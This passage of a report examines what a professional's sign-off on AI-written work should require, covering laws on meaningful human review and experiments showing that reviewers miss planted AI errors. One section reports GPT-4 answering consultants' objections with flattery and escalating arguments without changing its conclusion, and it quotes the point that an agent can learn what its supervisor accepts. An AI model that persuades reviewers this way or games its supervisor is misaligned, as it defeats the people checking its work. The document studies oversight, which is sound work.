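| Florida's question test | Fails, if anyone asks | Passes, if he was involved in the decisions |
| North Carolina's AI guidelines | Fails | Passes, if he could reproduce the output without AI |
| Texas engineering board's AI opinion | Probably passes, if the work is within her competence | Depends on how good his checks were |

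Missing the error does not by itself mean Daniel failed any of these standards. Applying most of them requires asking about his checks, and his understanding helps mainly because he can use it to decide what to check.

Ruth is not liable under laws that apply only when the result is wrong. If she signs 500 such documents and five contain a material error, she risks section 11 claims over only those five, although she did the same work on the rest. Whether she faces a claim therefore depends a good deal on luck. A duty like the one in *Healey* covers all 500, but it has little effect unless somebody asks her questions.

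### Laws that define meaningful human review

Some newer laws that apply across professions try to define when a human is really involved in an AI decision. Ruth would mostly meet their standards, because they focus on whether she understands the tool and has the power to overrule it.

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, for credit scoring, and in some regulated products, such as medical devices. It probably doesn't cover most software that drafts audit memos or company filings. The current text of the Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be "enabled" to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. For some systems that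 identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

A company can give an overseer the means to understand an output, but the overseer may still not understand it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this rule, finds that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on the system's provider and would be hard to enforce. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets "effectively overseen" more strictly, as requiring an overseer who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene. Under this interpretation, a person who rubber-stamps each output provides no meaningful oversight, even though they are part of every decision.

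Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set its start date at 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years, unless it is meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Under the same regulation, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but only to take measures to support that understanding.

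California's privacy regulations define human involvement more concretely. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody does this for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a job or housing, the business must generally notify consumers, explain the technology on request and let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Enough human involvement exempts them from these duties, as the National Law Review points out, so they have a reason to appoint reviewers and perhaps to exaggerate what those reviewers do.

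The agency dropped a plan to have a board member sign the certificates that some businesses must file about their cybersecurity audits. The signer must instead be an executive who is directly responsible for the audit and has "sufficient knowledge" of it to provide accurate information, and must certify under penalty of perjury. This seems better than choosing signers by job title, as section 302 does, because it makes the business look for someone who knows the work.

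In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". That wording took effect in February 2026 as part of a change that made automated decisions easier to use, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind the decision, and be able to change the outcome before it affects anyone. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough.

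The British test would apply even to the renewals that doctors review at a service like Doctronic, the AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Once doctors check only a sample, after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, even the sampled renewals would probably count as solely automated. They could still be legal, but because they depend on health data, the company would need the patient's explicit consent or one of two narrower legal grounds.

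### Whether there is a minimum level

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that laws like these leave out how much the human must understand. They propose a minimum, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which a person can still click "approve" but can't really oversee anything. Someone above it can do three things:

- test an output for unsupported steps and contradictions, however fluent it is;
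- rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without an AI summary;
- recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop.

Being very good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. The proposal doesn't require people to be able to do the whole job by hand. A doctor should be able to list the plausible diagnoses, notice contradictions and recognize when to escalate a case, but doesn't have to diagnose every patient without AI. Ruth would fall below the threshold because she can't rebuild the reasoning.

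Lin and colleagues think more accurate AI could make the problem worse. When a system is nearly always right, its users get little practice at finding and fixing errors, and nobody notices that their understanding has faded. When something unusual then happens, the users can't recover. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly at that point rather than decline steadily.

They don't measure where the threshold is, or show that there is one. Their graph of human understanding falling below a fixed line is an illustration, and they leave it to future studies to find out which abilities fade under which kinds of automation. Researchers could look for the threshold by asking a few hundred signers ten questions about a document and seeing how many catch a serious error in it. If signers who answer at least six correctly catch the error about 70 per cent of the time, and the rest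 catch it 20 per cent of the time, there is a threshold. If the rate falls by about seven points with each wrong answer, there is no threshold, and somebody has to choose an acceptable level.

A steady decline seems more likely for a whole document, even if each error has a sharp threshold. Once reviewers know that the lower Hyatt walkway hung from the upper one, they can see that the nut carries both. Without that fact, they will probably miss the problem. But a long document can contain a hundred kinds of error, each requiring different knowledge to catch. A reviewer who gradually forgets these facts will miss a few more errors each year, with no obvious point at which oversight stops.

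The minimum is easier to identify for a particular decision. In *Healey*, the judge held that the directors needed to know that debt due within 12 months generally counts as current. He identified the knowledge needed to catch that mistake only after it had happened. Lin and colleagues suggest doing this in advance by writing down what the person must understand, deciding how to test it without AI help, and describing what failure would look like. That seems useful even if there is no general threshold.

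They also argue that institutions shouldn't hold people responsible for outcomes they lack the understanding to check, which is harder to reconcile with professional law. The *BarChris* court held two directors liable whether or not they had read or understood the document. Excusing them would have given other directors a reason to stay ignorant. Their argument against blame works better for an employee whose manager expects 200 approvals an hour than for a director who can refuse to sign.

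### The case for liability without understanding

A signature could instead serve as a kind of warranty, without requiring the signer to understand the work. The signer would promise that the system has a good record and that someone will pay if the work is wrong. Section 11 already treats securities issuers in roughly this way, since they are liable for a false registration statement no matter how careful they were.

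The argument is strongest when understanding is expensive and errors are rare. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in one document in 1,000, and each error costs $2 million, for an average loss of $2,000 a document. If a signer needs 30 hours at $150 an hour to understand a document, and doing so catches half the errors, the signer spends $4,500 to save an average of $1,000. A set of automatic tests that costs $200 and catches 40 per cent of the errors would save $800. A signer who had to pay for every error would therefore buy the tests rather than spend 30 hours understanding the document, and there seems to be little reason to object if the victims receive full compensation.

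*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, supports part of this view. It argues that people need not understand every computation, and that oversight should be judged by how well it works in practice, not by whether there is a named reviewer. But it says a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it and a way to change the outcome, which liability alone doesn't provide. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes the opposite position, that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless". This seems too strong, because an approval backed by good tests and a promise to pay is worth something even if the signer understands little.

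The warranty approach depends on knowing the error rate. If the system is wrong once in 100 documents instead of once in 1,000, the same 30 hours would save $10,000 and be well worth the cost. These rates are hard to tell apart for a new kind of document, and a record of past approvals may not help. Lumbroso points out that an agent that has learned what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". If Ruth has approved 500 documents without understanding them, her approvals are very weak evidence that the system is reliable.

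Liability also works badly when the signer can't pay for all the harm. If the signer's savings and insurance come to $500,000, an error rate of one in 100 costs the signer at most $5,000 a document on average. Halving the error rate saves the signer at most $2,500, so the signer would still skip the 30 hours, even though they would prevent $10,000 of harm. Money also can't put right some harms, such as the deaths at the Hyatt Regency.

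The blame may also fall on someone with little control over the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Elish took from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If a company chooses the AI system, sets the deadline and gives a junior manager an hour to sign, making the manager liable won't improve the work much. Making the company liable would be better, since it can pay for more tests or more time.

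### Harm, reversibility and other checks

Liability and a good record may therefore be enough for work whose errors are minor and easy to undo, but not for a bridge. Canada's federal government already sorts automated decisions in a similar way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four levels, ranging from decisions with little impact that is brief and reversible to those with very high, irreversible impact. A system can make the final decision at the lower two levels, but a human must make it at the upper two. All but the lowest level also require an outside expert to review the system. The directive doesn't specify how well the human must understand each decision, so Ruth could make the final decision even at the highest level.

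One can start from the opening section's middle claim, that the signer has reasonable grounds to believe the work is right. A lower level, following a review procedure, is enough if an error would do little harm and would be easy to correct. The signer should be able to explain and defend the work if an error could do serious harm and either the harm would be permanent or nobody else is likely to catch the error in time. Requiring signers to be able to produce the work themselves rarely seems worthwhile, since it would rule out designs like the AI-generated roof layout in the previous section.

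| AI-written work | Harm from an error | Can it be reversed? | Who else will check? | What the signer should be able to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a staff survey | Small | Yes | Managers who know the staff | I followed a review procedure |
| Renewal of a mild skin cream | Usually small | Usually | The patient and the pharmacist | I have reasonable grounds |
| Renewal of metformin | Serious | Not always | A pharmacist, who may not see the kidney tests | I can explain why it is still safe |
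| Commentary on falling profit | Large losses for investors | Partly, through damages | An auditor, in a limited quarterly review | I can explain the main causes |
| Connection in a footbridge | Deaths | No | Perhaps another engineer | I can explain it, and someone independent has checked it |

A second check should reduce how much the signer needs to understand only if it is real and independent. Suppose a signer finds 60 per cent of serious errors and a colleague finds 60 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 serious errors, they miss 16. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and each finds only 20 per cent, they miss 64, whereas one careful signer working alone would miss 40. Using a second AI model as a check could also add little protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

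The required level of understanding can also vary within a document. The officer who signs for a reactor might rely on reasonable grounds for most of a 208-page chapter, particularly since the regulator will examine the application before anyone runs the reactor. But if ten of those pages explain why the fuel won't overheat, the officer should be able to defend them. Audit partners already treat significant judgements this way, as Florida's engineers do decisions that affect safety.

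Sometimes nobody available understands the work well enough to sign off on it. For these cases, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the work, narrowing the signer's role or giving the responsibility to someone who can handle it. An organisation can also make possible errors less harmful or easier to reverse. If a hospital can't find a doctor who can explain an AI system's new dosing schedule, it could try the schedule on a few closely monitored patients, at doses low enough to be safe even if the schedule is wrong. The doctor who approves the trial would then need to explain only why those doses are safe and when to stop.

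## How well reviewers catch errors in AI output and understand what they approve

How much understanding a signature should require depends partly on how well people review AI work in practice. A second check does little good if the reviewer misses most errors, and a duty to understand is hard to meet if working with AI leaves people understanding less. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, mainly with doctors, programmers and members of the public.

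Most of these experiments measure something close to the detection rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds. A few measure whether people can explain the work afterwards, which is a separate ability.

### Doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported. Four drafts contained planted errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

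In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful.

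The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch, so it can't show that the AI drafts caused the mistakes. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug anyway. The experiment also can't show how many faulty drafts reach real patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of audit logs from a large New York City health system, found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts offered to them. Professionals who ignore most drafts will pass on fewer errors, but the usage rate doesn't show whether they ignored the bad ones.

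### Faulty diagnostic advice

Teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the patients, and the other half received recommendations without those errors.

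About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Graders scored the doctors' diagnoses and reasoning without knowing who had received the faulty advice. Doctors with faulty advice averaged 73.3 per cent and the others 84.9 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only for the three patients they concerned, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

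Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI. It also doesn't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, which includes trusting the absence of a warning as well as trusting a machine's output. Researchers first described it in aviation, where a pilot might follow a wrong instruction from the autopilot or assume that no alarm means no fault. The reply about the stomach bug could mislead doctors in both ways, because it contained a wrong explanation and no warning of an emergency.

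Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

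A newer experiment with pathologists and other medical experts found fewer such errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In 29, they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure did not make switches from a correct judgement to a wrong one more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

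The chance that an expert would follow bad advice must have been higher than that 7 per cent, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may still have helped. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer first.

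### Adopting an answer instead of checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people would check AI answers that were easy to check. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles designed to invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to an AI chatbot could choose whether to consult it, and the researchers had secretly set it to answer about half the questions wrong.

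In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when its answers were correct and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own instead of working one out.

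People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0 per cent against 65.3 per cent for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. A signer's sincere belief that an AI-written document is right may therefore be weak evidence of how well he or she checked it.

Some participants in the third experiment had a reason to be careful, because they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants who got neither money nor feedback. But the wrong answers still harmed their performance. They got 45.5 per cent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

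This experiment changed money and feedback together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The difference is important for signers, who have plenty to lose but rarely get quick feedback. A finance chief may learn two years later that a quarterly report was misleading, or never learn it at all. (A later section covers experiments on holding people accountable for their decisions.)

Puzzles differ greatly from professional work. The participants were not experts, and a real reviewer would probably stop trusting a system that was wrong half the time. But anyone can check the price of the ball in a few seconds by adding two numbers. Checking why a company's profit fell takes much longer, so reviewers may be more tempted to accept the answer.

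### Asking the model to defend its work

Reviewers who doubt an AI system's answer often ask the system about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this with GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how the model replied to questions and objections.

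When a consultant objected, GPT-4 usually kept its original conclusion and argued for it more strongly. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be thorough, but didn't change its conclusion. After further objections, it used a wider mix of arguments, including displays of careful calculation and talk of what "we" had found. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

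The study describes how the model replied, but it is weaker evidence of how often the consultants gave in, at least in Walsh's account, which gives no figure. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may acknowledge mistakes more readily. A model that reverses its answer whenever someone objects would be no better for this purpose, because the reversal would not be evidence of an error either.

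Most of the consultants may not have challenged the model at all. The study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), which suggests that fewer than a third tried to validate the model's output. In an earlier experiment with the firm's consultants, even those warned that GPT-4 could be wrong did not challenge what it made up, according to Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023).

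Under the *BarChris* rule, accepting reassuring answers is not an investigation, and GPT-4's replies are a good reason to apply that rule to AI as well. If the finance chief whose AI-written commentary blamed freight costs asks the model whether it is sure, it could reply with a page of accurate figures about fuel prices and shipping rates. The finance chief could only find out whether freight costs were to blame by checking the ledger. The researchers also recommend checking facts outside the chat.

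### When explanations help and when they only persuade

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer without making them better at judging it. This matters because many proposals for overseeing AI rely on the system explaining its answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found signs of this problem. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

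To see why, suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI-written documents, 20 of which are wrong. Without explanations, she stops 8 of the wrong documents and 18 of the good ones. The table compares these results with her results when she is given two kinds of explanation. Persuasive explanations make her half as likely to stop any document, right or wrong. Explanations she can check help her stop more wrong documents and fewer good ones.

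| | Wrong documents stopped | Good documents stopped | Documents approved | Share of approved documents that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 174 | 6.9% |
| Persuasive explanation | 4 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 187 | 8.6% |
| Checkable explanation | 16 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 175 | 2.3% |

A company that measured only how often reviewers accepted the AI's work would see the persuasive explanation as a success. The checkable explanation hardly changes the number of approvals, but it prevents two-thirds of the errors that reviewers would otherwise approve.

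Citations can help or mislead reviewers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested their effect on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. The doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

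When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, doctors switched to CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought at least one source supported it, but in 17 of 50 if they thought none did. Citations are meant to have this effect. But the same trust did harm when the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

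These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although the researchers told them to judge the two separately. But CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the doctors rating a question found a supportive source, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. So it was reasonable for the doctors to give weight to the sources, although some were still misled.

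An AI's answer can have support from a source and still be wrong for the case at hand. For example, an AI might recommend the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant patient with rosacea, a skin condition. A textbook may correctly say that doxycycline treats rosacea, but pregnant patients should generally avoid it. To catch the error, the doctor has to check the answer against the patient's circumstances as well as the textbook.

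Explanations seem most useful when they point the reviewer to something outside the AI's own account, such as a patient's record, a company's ledger or a calculation she can repeat. Lumbroso proposes that explanations also state what would change the answer, for example that doxycycline is suitable unless the patient is pregnant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that Shang and colleagues showed such explanations can improve people's decisions with AI, and that Kim and colleagues found that wording that expresses uncertainty reduces overreliance.

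### Whether review improves the result

Doctors often do better with AI than without it, even when they miss some of its errors. In the CORA experiment, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse.

*AI Consilium* describes mixed results from randomised trials of GPT-4 and similar models. A 2024 trial found no significant improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning. A 2025 trial found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

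These results all compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. But an organisation that asks a professional to sign off wants to know whether that person's review improves work the AI has already done. In the 2025 and 2026 trials, doctors working with AI did not reliably beat the AI working alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone, according to Medical Economics.

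The CORA results show how this can happen. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, preventing an error each time. In another 171 decisions, the doctor started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, but the doctors did not adopt CORA's answer in 61 of them. Rejecting CORA's advice therefore lost about twice as many right answers as it saved. If the doctors had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have scored about 87 per cent instead of 82.6.

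This doesn't mean the doctors should have accepted every answer. In the experiment they could only keep an answer or change it, whereas a doctor in a clinic who disagrees with the software can order a test or ask a colleague. Settling those 92 disagreements correctly would have brought accuracy to about 91 per cent, higher than the doctors or CORA achieved alone. A reviewer's disagreement seems more useful as a reason to investigate than as a final decision.

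The 61 missed corrections also show that automation bias is only part of the problem. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found that people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Telling signers to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them worse reviewers, so they need a way to tell which answers deserve scepticism.

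### Programmers who let AI write the code

None of these results shows whether reviewers understood the work they approved. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured understanding more directly. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. They randomly chose which engineers could use an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz.

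The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who wrote the code by hand, according to Anthropic, which published the study. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why it fails. The AI group was only slightly faster, taking about 23 minutes on the tasks compared with about 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

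Debugging code requires much the same abilities that the opening section describes as understanding. An engineer has to work out what the code does and what would happen if part of it changed. The result suggests that someone can produce working software with AI and still be poorly prepared to explain why it works or notice when it doesn't.

The engineers' scores seemed to depend a good deal on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, about the same as those who had no AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, and people who like to ask questions may learn more anyway. Each group was also small, since only about 26 people used AI.

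The engineers asked questions in order to learn, while the consultants, who weren't helped by questioning GPT-4, were asking it whether it was right, so the two results may not conflict. To understand the work, a signer can reasonably ask a model how a calculation works, or what would happen if the price of steel rose by 10 per cent, and then verify the answer with a spreadsheet.

The experiment tested people doing a task, not reviewers of finished work, and the quiz came straight afterwards. Reviewers who never touch the task might understand even less, or they might make up for it by reading more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. A single session can show that people learned less about a new tool, but it can't show that experts lose what they already knew.

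### How developers review agents' code

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about overseeing AI agents that write software. Many of them found the agents' code hard to understand because they hadn't written it. One described their understanding as "very surface level" and had spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Every time an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

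The developers dealt with this by taking four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used tools or languages they didn't know.

Good tests can verify code that nobody has read. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and treat the code as a black box, which is a coherent position if the tests cover everything that matters. Relying on the agent's plan is riskier, because the agent may have done something else.

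The last shortcut is the most worrying for sign-off, because people trust the agent most where they are least able to judge its work. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer admitted to being no judge of Go, then said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer could truthfully have signed a statement that said only "I have reviewed this code."

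Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. Others read the code of existing products closely but let agents "run wild" on prototypes. These developers adjusted their effort to the stakes, much as the previous section recommends, but nobody checked whether they had judged the stakes correctly.

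The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. But the developers were experienced, used agents every week, and knew that agents made mistakes, so busier or less expert reviewers would probably take at least as many shortcuts.

### How far the results apply to real signatures

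The doctors in these experiments were mostly qualified, but their patients were fictional and mistakes carried no legal liability. Real liability might make doctors more careful, but real work also brings interruptions, deadlines and a queue of other documents, which make careful review harder. It's hard to say which effect is stronger, and it probably differs between an audit partner with a week to review a file and a doctor with 40 messages to answer before lunch.

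The errors in the experiments were also much more common than they should be in professional work. Four of the 18 messages to patients were faulty, and so was the advice for half the patients in the Pakistani trial. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when they see one only every few weeks (the next section covers this and the effect of length).

Most of the systems tested are now old. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the model behind CORA made more mistakes than current models do, so a current model would give a reviewer fewer errors to miss. But its remaining errors may be harder to spot than a misspelled drug name or a ball wrongly priced at ten cents. A detection rate of 33 per cent on one set of errors is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. To find out how well its own signers review a particular model's work, an organisation would have to test them on errors like the ones that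 model makes.

It is also unclear how the results carry over to other professions. An engineer can check a beam with a formula, which is often more decisive than any check a doctor can make on a fictional patient. An audit partner reviews the work of a team that may already have removed the obvious mistakes, leaving the subtle ones. Both might do better than the doctors on some errors and worse on others.

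The experiments also don't show whether reviewers who understand the work better catch more of its errors, because they generally measured either understanding or error detection, not both. Shen and Tamkin came closest to measuring both, since their quiz included debugging, but they didn't ask the engineers to review a finished program. A better test would have professionals review an AI-written document with several planted errors, then question them about the parts that were correct. If those who could explain the document caught far more of the errors, that would be a strong practical reason to require signers to understand what they sign. The requirement would need other reasons if they caught no more than everyone else, such as the need for someone who can answer questions when the work goes wrong.

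## Reviewing AI work that is too long to read in full

Even a reviewer who is good at spotting errors needs time to look for them. Suppose an AI system writes a report on a company that a client wants to buy, and the report contains 3,000 statements that a reviewer could check against a contract, a ledger or another source. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. The system could write another such report tomorrow. As systems improve, the reviewer also has to stay alert through longer stretches without errors.

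### Output grows and reading time does not

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito treats reviewers' workload as the number of documents multiplied by the time each one takes. Review works only while reviewers have enough hours for that workload. With AI, the workload can grow by a percentage every year, whereas organisations tend to add reviewers a few at a time, so the workload eventually exceeds the hours they have. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only about 2.6 years, the time the workload takes to double.

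The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, and some real increases have been much more sudden. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

More accurate AI doesn't solve this problem. A reviewer who doesn't know which statements are wrong has to check the same number whether 30 or 300 are wrong. Naito adds that a better system may also produce more work that people accept, which somebody then has to act on.

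Programmers already report being short of time. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, most of them engineers, for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22 per cent found it easier. Sixty per cent said they more often received changes that were too large, and 47 per cent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One developer said of colleagues who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

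### Fewer comments on longer changes

Those are people's own impressions, but public software projects keep records of their reviews. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield analysed 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed near 80 per cent, but review comments per thousand lines fell by more than half.

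The last two rows of this table follow from the study's monthly totals:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Most of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the average change with no detected AI use was 65 per cent longer. Changes with detected AI use were longer still and received no more comments. The share of changes reviewed barely moved, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have missed the fall.

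Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though. Someone can read code carefully, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. If an AI tool has already fixed the spelling and formatting, a reviewer has less to say, and a single comment on the design may be more useful than many on style. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent said their reviews had shifted towards such higher-level concerns. The count also leaves out any summary a reviewer writes of the whole change, and it includes lines in software-generated files, which nobody would normally read.

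Other flaws could mean that attention fell more than it appears. Some reviewers post AI-written comments under their own names without reading them, and the study probably counted those as human. About three-quarters of ordinary changes received no comment on any particular line, so the averages depend on a minority of changes. The figures are good evidence that reviewers are writing less about each line, but weaker evidence that they are reading less.

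### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something if they seldom find it. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for a target on a screen missed 7 per cent of targets when half the searches contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of searches did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists examine the same breast cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30 per cent when the cancers were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancers were common. The effect seems to get worse when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super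 Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game that asked players to spot illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

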